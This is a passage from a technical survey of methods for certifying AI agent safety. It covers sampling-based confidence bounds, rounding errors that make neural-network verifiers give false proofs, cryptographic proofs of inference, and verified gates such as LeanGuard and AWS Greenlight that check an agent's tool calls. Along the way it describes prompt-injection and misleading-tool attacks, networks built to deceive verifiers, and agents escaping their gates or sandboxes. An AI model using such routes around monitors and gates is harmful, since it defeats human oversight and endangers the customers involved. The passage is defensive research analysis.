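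With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even θ = 2 gives a table with 2.5 billion rows and 2.5 billion columns. The construction also covers only one layer with a single attention head, and Agarwal and colleagues have not run it on a real transformer.

A statistical test can also check whether a model that can only be sampled is close to a given automaton. Their distance is the sum, over all texts, of the absolute difference between the probabilities they assign. If it is at most ε, the probability of any set of texts differs by at most ε/2. For example, if the automaton never issues an unconfirmed refund, a model within ε of it does so with a probability of at most ε/2. But the number of samples required grows almost in proportion to the number of possible texts, so even two-token texts require something like 100 million samples. The stated guarantee is also too strong. It covers all distances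 on either side of ε, but the test it relies on separates only distances below ε/3 from distances above ε.

### Confidence intervals over many prompts

A company that deploys an agent needs to know how it behaves on more than one prompt. In statistical certification, an evaluator specifies a distribution of prompts, samples prompts from it independently, and counts how often the model violates a given rule. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a programming language for writing such distributions. A Lumos program represents scenarios as a graph, picks random parts of it, and uses templates to turn them into prompts.

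The count then gives a confidence interval, usually by the Clopper–Pearson method. If n independent samples contain no violation, the 95% interval for the violation rate runs from 0 to

1 − 0.025^(1/n).

For 1,000 clean samples the upper limit is 0.37%. Getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,700.

A 95% confidence interval can miss the true rate through bad luck in sampling, and no one could tell from the data that it had. If many people repeated the sampling, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. By contrast, a bound from a sound proof can be wrong only if one of its assumptions is false, such as the assumption that the verifier's code is correct. The interval also describes only an average over the chosen distribution, whereas the network premise covers every safe state.

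Sampling requires only the ability to run the system. BEAVER also needs next-token probabilities, so outsiders cannot use it on a model that they can reach only through a provider's interface. Chaudhary and colleagues consider the guarantee from black-box sampling the strongest attainable for real deployments. BEAVER can also supply exact bounds for each prompt while sampling supplies a confidence interval over prompts. Combining them this way, Chaudhary and colleagues found with 95% confidence that Qwen3-4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under an adversarial distribution of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues found that, for each of their five models, at least 42% of the prompts in their email distribution were risky.

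### From one call to a thousand

An agent makes many tool calls, and small risks add up. Suppose each call has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule. If the calls are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 calls is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Without independence, the only general upper limit is the union bound, which adds the individual risks.

| Calls | Lowest possible risk | Risk if calls are independent | Union bound |
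|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 100% |

If each call has a 0.1% risk of a violation, the union bound for a run of 1,000 calls is 100%, which is uninformative. The actual risk that a run contains a violation could be anywhere from 0.1%, if the violations all occur in the same 0.1% of runs, to 100%, if each occurs in a different run. Keeping the union bound at 1% for 1,000 calls would require a risk of at most 0.001% per call, and establishing that by sampling would take about 370,000 samples without a violation.

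Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, apply the same arithmetic to the parts of an agent. They divide its safeguards into three layers. One checks the plan against the user's instructions and rules, one checks that the agent is certified for the current situation, and one supervises execution. Each layer has a probabilistic contract, under which its guarantee holds with a stated probability if its assumption holds. One layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption. If each guarantee holds with probability 0.99, then by the union bound all three hold with probability at least 0.97.

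A more precise formula multiplies the probability that the first guarantee holds by the probability that the second holds given the first, and so on. The same rule also applies to repeated calls. If the risk of a violation on the next call is at most 0.1% after every possible violation-free history, the chance of a violation in 1,000 calls is at most 63%, even if the calls are not independent. But the per-call bound has to hold for every history that the agent might encounter, while BEAVER's holds for one.

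Experiments give reason to doubt that the risk stays constant. *SafeMT* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle text and images, reports that harmful responses become more frequent as conversations get longer. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations that become unsafe as a whole even though every turn passes its own check. Bensalem and colleagues add that layers built on the same language model may fail together. They regard their formulas as a target for certification, not yet as usable certificates, because standard sampling theory assumes independent observations and an agent's successive steps are not independent.

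One remedy for dependence between turns is to count whole conversations, because then only the conversations have to be independent. Chaudhary and colleagues describe a specification by Wang and colleagues in which related harmful questions form a graph and the model answers the questions along a random path. A conversation fails if any answer is harmful. The certificate still depends on how realistic the simulated user is. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the frequency of rare harmful outputs for single questions only, and note that longer conversations require a model of how the user responds.

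### When an attacker chooses the prompt

A low average violation rate can hide prompts on which the model always fails. The email distribution of Wadhwa and colleagues contains 10,000 prompts. If a model always broke the rule on ten of them and never on the others, its violation rate would be 0.1%, but an attacker who found one of the ten would succeed every time. Bounds for individual prompts don't solve this, because changing a single word creates a new prompt with its own tree of replies, and there are far too many prompts to check.

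Researchers can include an adversary in the distribution. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) studies agents that choose from a public collection of tools that third parties can add to. In each trial, a language model generated misleading tools over ten rounds, adapting them to what the agent had just chosen. The agent passed only if it chose a suitable tool in every round. For tools with labels such as "official" or "v2", the certified upper limit on the pass rate was about 20%. The limit is low partly because the agent had to choose well ten times in a row. An agent with an independent 85% chance of choosing well in each round would also pass about 20% of trials. The agents used fairly small models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

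Such a certificate can show that an agent is fragile, but a good result would apply only to attackers who behave like the simulated one. Real attackers can search for the worst prompt instead of drawing one at random. They can also repeat a prompt in fresh conversations, where the replies are independent samples. If a prompt works 0.1% of the time, 1,000 attempts give them a 63% chance of at least one success.

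## The difference between the verified network and the one that runs

Network verifiers usually prove properties of a mathematical function over the real numbers. A computer evaluates a slightly different function, because it stores numbers with limited precision and rounds after almost every operation. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic. The network premise is about the actions the running network produces, so a proof about the exact function doesn't establish that premise without a further argument.

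### Why the same weights give different outputs

The common 32-bit floating-point format keeps 24 binary digits of a number. It can store 16,777,216, which is 2²⁴, but not 16,777,217, which it rounds to 16,777,216. Adding the same three numbers in two different orders therefore gives two different answers:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

The exact answer is 1. The 64-bit format can store 16,777,217 and gives 1 in both orders, so precision matters as well as order.

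A neuron in a large network adds up thousands of products. A graphics processor splits this sum into pieces, adds them in parallel and combines the results. How it splits the sum depends on the hardware, the software library and the shape of the data. On a language-model server, that shape keeps changing because the server batches several customers' requests together, cuts long prompts into chunks and reuses stored results from earlier requests.

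*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares runs of the same prompts alone and in various batches on vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. With Llama 3.1 8B, the next-token scores were identical in only 177 of 296 comparisons. Most such differences are tiny, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice. In principle, the refund agent could issue a call on a busy server that it would not have issued on an idle one. This also affects the bounds of Wadhwa and colleagues, because the token probabilities come from the verifier's own runs of the model and the live server may compute slightly different ones.

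### False proofs

Jia and Rinard (2020) were the first to show that this gap leads to false proofs, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, on two image classifiers. They darkened each test image until the verifier could only just prove that its label would survive small changes to the pixels. Then they searched for a permitted change that made the real program misclassify the image. With 32 images from each of two datasets and five ways of computing the same layers, they succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster than the other four but has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

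Those images were chosen to lie almost exactly at the limit of what the verifier could prove. Murray tested whether ordinary images are also at risk, using a formally verified certifier that computes in exact fractions. For three normally trained networks, the search found false certificates only for changes of about 0.000002 or less, which are far too small to matter. At the usual sizes, it found none on ordinary test images. Murray then altered the weights to greatly increase the rounding errors while leaving the exact function almost unchanged. The certifier still certified most images, but the search now refuted 24 certificates for a digit classifier, 204 for a clothing classifier and 370 for a photograph classifier. Rounding is therefore a small risk in a small, honestly trained network, but a serious one if the weights come from someone trying to deceive the verifier.

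Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A theoretically sound verifier correctly bounds the network's exact output. A practically sound verifier bounds every output the deployed program might return.

Suppose a verifier computes the three-number sum with interval arithmetic, rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. If it computes (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1, nothing needs rounding and the result is the interval [1, 1]. This contains the exact answer, but not the 0 that a program would return if it computed (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216. If the verifier follows the program's order, it gets [0, 2], which contains both.

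Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic always produces an interval containing the exact result of a sum. The interval also contains the deployed program's result if the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. But if the program may add in any order, there are sums for which the verifier's interval misses a possible output. Simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first don't solve this, and the researchers suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. More advanced forms of bound propagation, including CROWN, have the same weakness, because on a plain sum of constants they do no better than intervals.

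The same researchers showed that someone who controls the weights can build a network that behaves well in one environment and badly in another. One of their digit classifiers was right on 98.11% of test images when a graphics processor handled them in batches of ten. With the same processor, library and weights, it was right on 0.11% when the processor handled the images one at a time.

The researchers gave networks of this kind to eight verifiers: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. None reliably detected the bad behaviour in a precision-sensitive network. Of three networks sensitive to the order of additions, all eight verifiers caught the easiest, four caught the next and none caught the hardest. The precision-sensitive networks did show the bad behaviour they were designed to show, but the hardest order-sensitive network never did in the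 eight environments the researchers tried, so that failure remains theoretical.

### Adding a margin for rounding

One remedy is to prove slightly more than the policy needs. For the car on the straight road, Marabou could prove the inequality with 1.24 in place of 1.25, and a separate proof could show that rounding never moves the network's output by more than 0.01. Together, the two results give the 1.25 that the theorem about the car requires. Jia and Rinard point out that choosing a margin that looks generous is not enough, because a network's rounding errors can be much larger than expected.

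Murray proves such a margin for image and data classifiers. The exact-arithmetic certifier accepts an input if the network's top score leads every other score by more than Lε, where ε is the largest permitted change to the input and L limits how quickly the lead can shrink. The new certifier requires a lead of more than Lε + E, where E bounds the effect of rounding at every input within ε of the original. The theory has a machine-checked proof, but the program that applies it does not. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified. In the last column, the certifier also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic to obtain a smaller E.

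| Classifier | Exact arithmetic | 32-bit, worst-case E | 32-bit, measured E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

Adding the margin loses few proofs for three of these networks but many for the fourth, whose inputs are very large compared with ε. Other methods can lose far more. GPUPoly, an earlier verifier that allows for rounding at every multiplication, proved almost nothing in its 32-bit mode on four of the five networks in Murray's comparison.

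Lower precision makes the problem much worse. The worst-case rounding error of a sum grows roughly with n·u, where n is the number of terms and u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. u is about 1/17,000,000 in the 32-bit format and 1/2,048 in the standard 16-bit format. The photograph classifier has 3,072 input values, so at 16 bits n·u is 1.5 and the bound is useless. Murray's method certified no inputs for any network at that precision. Language models usually run at 16 bits or fewer. Many processors add 16-bit products at 32-bit precision, which reduces the error, but the theory does not yet cover this or the specialised programs that run on graphics processors.

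### Changing the arithmetic

Engineers can avoid having to bound the rounding error by changing the deployed system so that it computes exactly the function that the verifier analyses. For a controller with few inputs, they can round the inputs to a grid and run the deployed program on every grid point, as Jia and Rinard did for the aircraft networks. The rounding step added only about 2% to the running time.

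Larger networks can use integers, which add up to the same result in any order, provided no total exceeds the largest number the format can store. Using integers needn't make verification harder in principle. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) proves that, for linear properties, checking a reduced-precision network is in NP, as it is with exact arithmetic.

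Converting a network to integer arithmetic produces a different network. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) converted Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model, to integer arithmetic throughout. The integer version's most likely next token matched that of the usual 16-bit version at 86.3% of positions in a test text. Integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of their 16-bit versions on tests of knowledge and arithmetic, so the conversion does little damage to ability. But a proof about the integer model would not apply to the 16-bit one, so the company would have to deploy the integer model to benefit from the proof.

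A server can also keep floating-point numbers and fix the order of operations. vLLM and a rival program, SGLang, both offer modes intended to make a model's output independent of the batch. Qin and colleagues tested four configurations of these modes. With the model Gemma 3 4B, every configuration produced some mismatches when the batch changed, and when the server split the prompt differently or reused stored results. In both vLLM configurations, all 90 comparisons between different ways of splitting the prompt failed.

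Qin and colleagues built Vosti, a server program with a two-part proof of determinism. The first part covers scheduling and storage, and shows that the scores for the next token depend only on the tokens of that conversation. It relies on every stored result being equal to what the model would compute afresh from the same text. The second part covers the programs that run on the graphics processor, and shows that they perform the same operations in the same order for a request, whatever else is in the batch. The proof is about 65,000 lines long, for 14,000 lines of server code, and still assumes that the compiler, the processor and the translation between the two parts are correct. In tests on seven models, all 5,488 comparisons matched exactly.

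Determinism makes inference slower. Vosti is slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that throughput fell by 56% when a single request in a batch needed deterministic output, because the whole batch then had to use slower programs. *CoRun* (2026) reduces the slowdown by controlling the shape of each batch, and achieves 15–324% more throughput than servers that use the slower programs.

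A deterministic server can still be wrong. Qin and colleagues give the example of one that always returns zeros. Determinism gives a verifier one definite function to analyse, but the verifier still has to bound attention, and it must follow the server's order of operations when it does.

### Verifying the network's code

Another approach treats the network as an ordinary program and verifies its source code, including the rounding. This can reveal faults that do not appear in exact arithmetic. For example, the function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of ReLU, should never decrease as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic its value is 0.9375 at x = 15 and slightly smaller at the third 32-bit number above 15.

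In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 neural network verification problems written in C. The largest networks had 170,000 parameters. With 15 minutes of processor time per problem, the tools gave a correct answer in 11% of cases on average and an incorrect one in 3%. The most productive tool, CBMC, was right 371 times and wrong 121 times, while ESBMC solved 162 problems and made no errors. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Even a successful proof would cover the C code and not the machine code, so the compiler would still have to be trusted.

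### Proving which model produced an output

A customer who uses a model over the internet also has to trust that the provider runs the model it advertises. Cryptographic proofs of inference can replace some of this trust. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then sends its reply with a proof that the committed weights produce that reply from the customer's prompt. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights.

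These proofs have become much faster to produce. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that an earlier system would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion parameters. Solberg's system proves a 4,096-token sequence through Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, which is still 41 to 50 times as long as computing the sequence. The proof is 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. It covers every generated token and the random choices in sampling. However, about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and produces proofs of about 19 MB, but each proof covers only one token by default.

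Both systems prove statements about an integer version of the model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system for the floating-point model that a provider already serves. It checks a random sample of the computation and allows each sampled step its own rounding error, so its guarantee is weaker. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply without being caught. That might not matter to a customer who only wants to know that the provider isn't substituting a cheaper model, but a few altered tokens in a refund call are enough to send the money to another card.

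Even an exact proof shows only that the reply came from the committed weights. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a provider with private weights can declare a large model but commit to weights that make it do only the work of a small one. Every proof is then valid, but the customer doesn't get the large model's capability. To rule this out, the customer needs independent evidence about the committed weights.

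A proof of inference shows which model ran, but not whether that model is safe. If someone had also proved a safety property of the same weights under the same arithmetic, the two proofs together would show that the property applied to a particular reply. A proof of inference alone can be just as valid for a bad reply as for a good one. For example, if the reply that offered the tablet customer a refund to the wrong card had come with such a proof, it would have been valid.

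## Proving the software around the model instead of the model

In the case Uddin and colleagues reported, a program outside the model blocked the call that would have sent a refund to the wrong card. Engineers can verify a program like that without knowing anything about the network. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker (2026) defines an AI agent as something that runs models and tools in a loop, and the loop itself is ordinary code.

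To see how this changes the carry-over rule, put a gate G between the network and the tools. When the network proposes action a in state s, the gate passes on

G(s, a) = a if a is in P(s), and "do nothing" otherwise.

For the refund agent, doing nothing is permitted in every safe state, so G(s, a) is in P(s) for any action a. The network premise then holds for the network and the gate together, even if the network is badly trained or is following an attacker's instructions. This requires the gate to compute P(s) correctly from the real state, and every tool call must go through the gate. A gate for a car would need a different fallback, such as full braking.

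### A model that may return anything

Moon and Varshney prove a result of this kind for an agentic framework, the software that calls the model, reads its output and runs the tools. They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and declare the model as a method with a return type but no body. Because there is no body to analyze, the verifier has to prove the program safe for every value of that type. This treatment is called "havoc" semantics. The return type, Action, lists the kinds of action the framework offers and their arguments.

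For the refund agent, the type might contain "ask for confirmation", "do nothing" and "refund order n to card c". The program compares c with the card on the order, so the verifier only has to check two cases instead of every card number. If the cards match, the program may send the refund, and if they differ, it sends nothing. This keeps the proof short even though the set of possible actions is enormous. The proof also doesn't involve the conversation, so nobody needs a formula for all conversations in which the customer hasn't confirmed.

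### From the abstract model to the program

Moon and Varshney describe both an abstract model and the real program as systems that move from state to state. In state s, an action a from the AI produces a boundary event e, such as a request to the payment service, and a new state s′. A rejected action produces an event with no effect. The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) that every step must satisfy.

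The program refines the abstract model if somebody can supply a relation between their states and a relation between their events that meet three conditions:

1. The two starting states are related.
2. Whenever the program takes a step on action a from a state related to an abstract one, the abstract model can take a step on the same action. The two steps produce related events and end in related states.
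3. If the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the program's step satisfies the program's policy.

The theorem's one other premise is that the abstract model satisfies its policy for every possible sequence of actions. It follows that every step of the program satisfies the program's policy, whatever the AI does.

The proof starts with any run of the program and the sequence of actions the AI chose in it. Condition 1 relates the starting states, and condition 2 then gives an abstract run, built step by step from the same actions. The abstract model is safe for every sequence of actions, so it is safe for this one, and by condition 3 the program's run is safe too. The proof does not depend on why the AI chose those actions.

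For the refund agent, the abstract model could be the table of four states plus the rule that an action outside P(s) changes nothing. The program would be the loop with its database connection. The relation between events would pair an actual request to the payment service with the abstract action "refund to the original card".

### What the PocketFlow proof covers

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a minimalist open-source framework that moves an agent around a graph of tasks. Language models wrote the specification, the model of the program and the proof, and Dafny checked each path through the graph in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. The proof covers an interface with four kinds of action. It establishes that the agent reads files only inside its workspace folder, calls only tools on an approved list, and stops after a set number of steps.

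These rules are much weaker than the refund rules. If the refund tool is on the approved list, they allow a refund to any card. The file rule may also be weaker than it sounds, because the formal statement only requires each path to start with the workspace folder's name. The path "/work/../private" starts with "/work" but leads out of that folder, unless other code resolves the path first. The theorem allows conditions on a call's arguments and on the state, so a policy could name the permitted card, but somebody has to write it.

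A proof can also succeed without protecting anything. In one experiment, the workflow read documents from an approved list, but the specification template had fields only for files and tools. A language model that could see the workflow's code left the tool field unused. The rule that every recorded tool call must be on the approved list therefore always held, because no tool calls were recorded. Dafny accepted the proof, which also passed three extra checks meant to catch weak specifications.

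The trusted base still contains the written policy, the relations between model and program, Dafny and its compiler, and a small amount of code that turns the model's raw text into a typed action. Dafny compiles the verified program to Python. Moon and Varshney tested the Python version on a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted ones. But their proof doesn't cover the Python runtime, timing, concurrency or hardware.

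The guarantee also depends on a narrow interface. If one of the actions is "run this shell command", the program can follow its policy while the command does anything the operating system allows.

### One refund call through LeanGuard

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, verify a gate with rules detailed enough for refunds. They wrote both the gate, LeanGuard, and its rules in Lean 4, a programming language that is also a theorem prover. LeanGuard intercepts each tool call, gathers evidence from the live database and a journal of earlier events, and evaluates three kinds of rule:

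- A permit places an action in an authorised class. LeanGuard denies any call that satisfies no permit.
- A requirement adds a condition that must also hold.
- A forbid blocks the call outright.

Write p, r and f for the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to a call. The decision is

allow ⇔ (p₁ or p₂ or …) and (r₁ and r₂ and …) and not (f₁ or f₂ or …) and no evaluation error.

The last term deals with missing evidence. Suppose a rule requires that nobody has refunded the order yet, and the order record fails to load. A program that treated the missing record as proof of no refund would let the payment through. LeanGuard treats missing or malformed data as an error, and any error leads to a denial.

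Rules can also refer to the past. They can require that a condition held at the previous relevant event, that it held at least once, or that it has held ever since some event. For example, a rule can allow a return only if the agent has already looked up the status of that order.

The table shows how τ²-Bench's retail rules apply to the tablet case, in which the customer had paid with a gift card but wanted the refund on a Mastercard.

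| Part of the formula | Condition | Source of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | The return tool is one of the agent's tools | The call | Holds |
| Requirement | The arguments have the right form | The call | Holds |
| Requirement | The customer has proved their identity and owns the order | Database and journal | Holds |
| Requirement | The agent has looked up the order's status | Journal | Holds |
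| Requirement | The order has been delivered | Database | Holds |
| Requirement | The customer has confirmed exactly this call | Confirmation record | Holds |
| Requirement | The money goes to the original payment method or an existing gift card | Database | Fails |
| Forbid | None in the retail rules | – | – |

LeanGuard denies the call if any requirement fails, however persuasive the conversation was. If the agent instead proposes a refund to the gift card and the customer confirms it, every requirement is met and LeanGuard allows the call.

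LeanGuard's design assumes a trusted screen where the customer sees the exact proposal and confirms it. It doesn't try to recognise consent in a conversation, because no formula can do that reliably. The confirmation is valid once, for that call, with those arguments, in that state of the database. Text in a tool's output never counts as evidence, so a planted note saying the customer has already agreed has no effect.

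LeanGuard also records a reservation before the tool runs. If the payment service doesn't answer, the reservation stays in place, and the agent can't simply issue the refund again. This prevents one cause of double payment. A retry inside the payment service could still cause one, because it would happen beyond the gate. Ruling that out requires a tool contract that the service meets.

The code that evaluates the rules could contain a mistake, particularly in the rules about the past. Sankar and colleagues therefore define every rule again, independently of that code, in linear temporal logic, a standard logic for statements about sequences of events. Their soundness theorem shows that, for every policy and every context (a proposed call, the evidence and the history), if LeanGuard returns "allow", the context satisfies the policy's formula under the independent definition. The runtime sends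 a call to its tool only after an "allow". Lean checks the proofs once, when somebody builds the policy, so proof checking doesn't delay calls.

The theorem shows that LeanGuard applies its rules correctly, but not that the rules keep an order out of the state Breach. Showing that still requires a check like the one on the table of four states.

### Customer-service tasks

Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 rules for the retail, airline and telecom parts of τ²-Bench in 583 lines of Lean. Five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters each attempted 278 tasks under three conditions: no gate, a gate that only reported a denial, and a gate that also named the broken rule and gave a hint.

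| | No gate | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that took effect | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Calls blocked | – | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions later carried out properly | – | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Runs in which a judge model saw a violation | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The two zeros follow from the design, because the gate passes on only the calls it allows. The 33 forbidden calls came from 28 of the 1,390 runs without a gate. The true number is probably higher, because Sankar and colleagues found them by replaying the runs, and a replay can't show whether the customer had consented. In the runs with a gate, LeanGuard stopped 338 attempts to change something without the customer's confirmation.

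With feedback, the drop in completed tasks is small enough to be due to chance, though this one average doesn't fully capture how much work a gate leaves unfinished. Feedback also made agents less likely to repeat a denied call. The model with 2 billion parameters made 271 blocked attempts at 141 different actions when it received a bare denial, compared with 144 attempts at 104 actions when it received feedback.

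For the last row of the table, the largest of the five models checked the transcripts for broken rules. Sankar and colleagues audited the 88 runs it flagged in the feedback condition. Some of its findings were wrong. For example, it flagged 18 activations of phone roaming even though the simulator had reported that the phone was abroad. Other findings concerned rules that nobody had written in Lean, such as when to hand a customer over to a person.

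A smaller group came from false evidence. No real customer took part, so another call to a language model replaced the confirmation screen, and it sometimes recorded consent incorrectly. One recorded approval left out the customer's limit on the payment, so LeanGuard applied its rules correctly to a confirmation the customer hadn't given in that form.

Lean can search for a correction instead of leaving it to the agent. It tries up to 32 changes to a denied call and returns the first that it can prove the policy allows. Changing a call can fix only denials caused by its argument values, which made up 252 of the 1,613 denials under the rules. Most of the others needed a different tool, an earlier step or the customer's approval. Lean found a proved repair for 88 of the 252, in a median time of 2 milliseconds. In 64 of these, it redirected a refund to the original payment method, as the tablet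 case also required.

Sankar and colleagues ran this search after the experiments, so the agents never received the repairs. In live use, a repaired call would have to pass the gate again, and a confirmation for a refund to one card wouldn't authorise a refund to another. The proof shows only that the policy allows the new call, not that the customer wants it.

### Attacks, and a gate that allows only reading

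The second benchmark, DTap, tests agents against attackers. In a direct attack the harmful instruction is in the request, and in an indirect attack it is in material that the agent reads. Sankar and colleagues gave the agents permission to read the customer's own records and public data, but not to change anything. The table gives success rates without the gate and with it.

| Domain | Ordinary tasks | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
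|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% | 13.0% → 1.2% |
| Customer service | 71.1% → 29.0% | 72.4% → 7.2% | 20.9% → 10.8% |
| Travel | 66.6% → 0.0% | 64.3% → 0.0% | 19.8% → 9.7% |
| Medical | 45.9% → 0.3% | 53.8% → 14.2% | 41.2% → 2.0% |
| Finance | 86.7% → 0.0% | 35.6% → 0.0% | 27.6% → 0.0% |
| Legal | 9.2% → 0.0% | 55.0% → 0.0% | 4.6% → 0.0% |
| Operating-system files | 22.2% → 3.0% | – | 5.3% → 0.0% |
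| All | 53.1% → 12.5% | 57.9% → 5.9% | 22.3% → 3.8% |

With the gate, agents failed 1,918 ordinary cases that they had solved without it. LeanGuard had refused to register the patient in 992 of these cases, and in another 810 it had refused some other change for which the agent had no authority or approval. An agent that may not write anything can't make any trade, whether fraudulent or legitimate. These results therefore measure the effect of read-only permissions much more than the quality of the rules.

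Telecom is the exception, because its ordinary tasks rarely require changing a record. The gate stopped nearly all direct attacks there without reducing performance on ordinary tasks. But telecom doesn't test whether a gate can tell a legitimate change from a harmful one when both are possible, which the τ²-Bench experiment tests only without an attacker. The DTap rates also exclude runs that ended without a verdict, about 10% of runs without the gate and 14% of runs with it.

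LeanGuard stopped 5,792 calls because it couldn't determine what they would do. Almost half were general shell commands, the kind of action that Moon and Varshney warn about. Denying these calls preserves the guarantee but makes the gate poorly suited to agents that work mostly through a command line.

### Harm that needs no forbidden call

With the gate and feedback in place, 289 attacks on DTap still succeeded. LeanGuard allowed no changes to records in these runs, and in 158 of them it allowed no tool calls. The harm was in the agents' replies to users, which misstated a bill, invented a company policy, asked for card details under a pretext or gave a manipulated diagnosis. Some customer-service and travel attacks are judged only on the reply, and 30.2% of those succeeded with the gate, compared with 41.0% without it.

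A reply to a customer also affects the world, but a gate on tool calls doesn't examine it. A verified program could check the reply's length or look for card numbers in it, but it couldn't check whether the reply is true. Moon and Varshney therefore exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their guarantee. Their policies can refer only to typed actions and their arguments, the resulting events, and the state of the system.

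For the same reason, the proof doesn't cover the quality of permitted work. Suppose the refund agent may add a summary of each complaint to the order record. A gate can ensure that the summary goes into the right record, but it would also let an inaccurate summary through. For sensitive content on DTap, LeanGuard requires a second party to have approved the exact text, but that approval doesn't show that the text is correct.

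How much of the possible harm a gate on tool calls covers depends on the agent. The worst thing the refund agent can do is probably misdirect money, which requires a tool call. For an agent that mainly gives medical advice, the gate covers very little of the possible harm.

### Routes around the gate

All of these proofs assume that the agent can affect the outside world only through the gate. Moon and Varshney call this assumption "effect exclusivity". A proof about the gate's code can't establish it, because the agent could bypass that code through an open network connection, a direct call to another program, or a bug in the operating system. In July 2026, agents under evaluation reached outside systems by a route their evaluators had not intended.

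Engineers normally close such routes with a sandbox, which confines the agent's whole process and cuts off its access to files and networks. Sandboxes usually rely on careful engineering and audits rather than a formal proof. Moon and Varshney give the example of Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that lets a program gain privileges it shouldn't have. It existed for nearly a decade before its disclosure in April 2026. They recommend using the verified framework to block forbidden actions and a sandbox to limit the damage if something gets past it.

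The other assumption is that the evidence is true. LeanGuard takes its facts from the database and from the program that connects it to each application, and its theorem covers neither. If the order record shows the wrong original card, LeanGuard will approve a refund to that card. This assumption is much easier to check than the one about the network, because the evidence consists of named fields in a known format, and a company can test how it reads them without considering what a language model might do.

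### AWS Greenlight

Companies can already buy gates of this kind. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced one in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025). It intercepts every tool call and checks it against rules written in Cedar. VentureBeat's *AWS goes beyond prompt level safety with automated reasoning in AgentCore* reports the company's example of a customer-service agent that may refund up to $100 and must pass anything larger to a person. AWS put the rule outside the agent because prompt injection can subvert the agent's own reasoning.

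AWS Greenlight, which the company released as a preview in December 2026, also analyses the rules before they take effect. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* describes the process:

1. A team chooses documents, such as procedures and security standards, and logs of earlier tool calls. A language model drafts rules from them.
2. Automated reasoning looks for conflicts between the rules and for paths to resources that the agent shouldn't reach.
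3. The team sees which recorded calls a proposed change would have blocked, and decides whether to approve it.
4. Greenlight installs the approved rules in AWS's gateway for agents or in an open-source sandbox, where the agent can't change them.

Greenlight denies access to every tool and network destination that the team hasn't allowed.

The main advance is in the second step. According to the analyst Frank Dickson, quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a solver checks every order in which the agent could call its tools for one that breaks a rule. It can also find permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. For example, an agent allowed to read customer records and email any address can leak those records without making an unusual call, and a gate that checks each call in isolation would miss the leak.

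In terms of the carry-over rule, the solver checks the condition on the model, which is that permitted actions never lead out of the safe states. The gateway enforces the network premise. The tool premise remains an assumption, as AWS's documentation acknowledges. As CBINEWS reports, the analysis assumes that tools correctly report what they did, so the proof doesn't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". The permissions check applies only to the gateway the customer names and doesn't establish whether the agent can reach another. A rule written for one spelling of a value misses other spellings, and some checks end without an answer.

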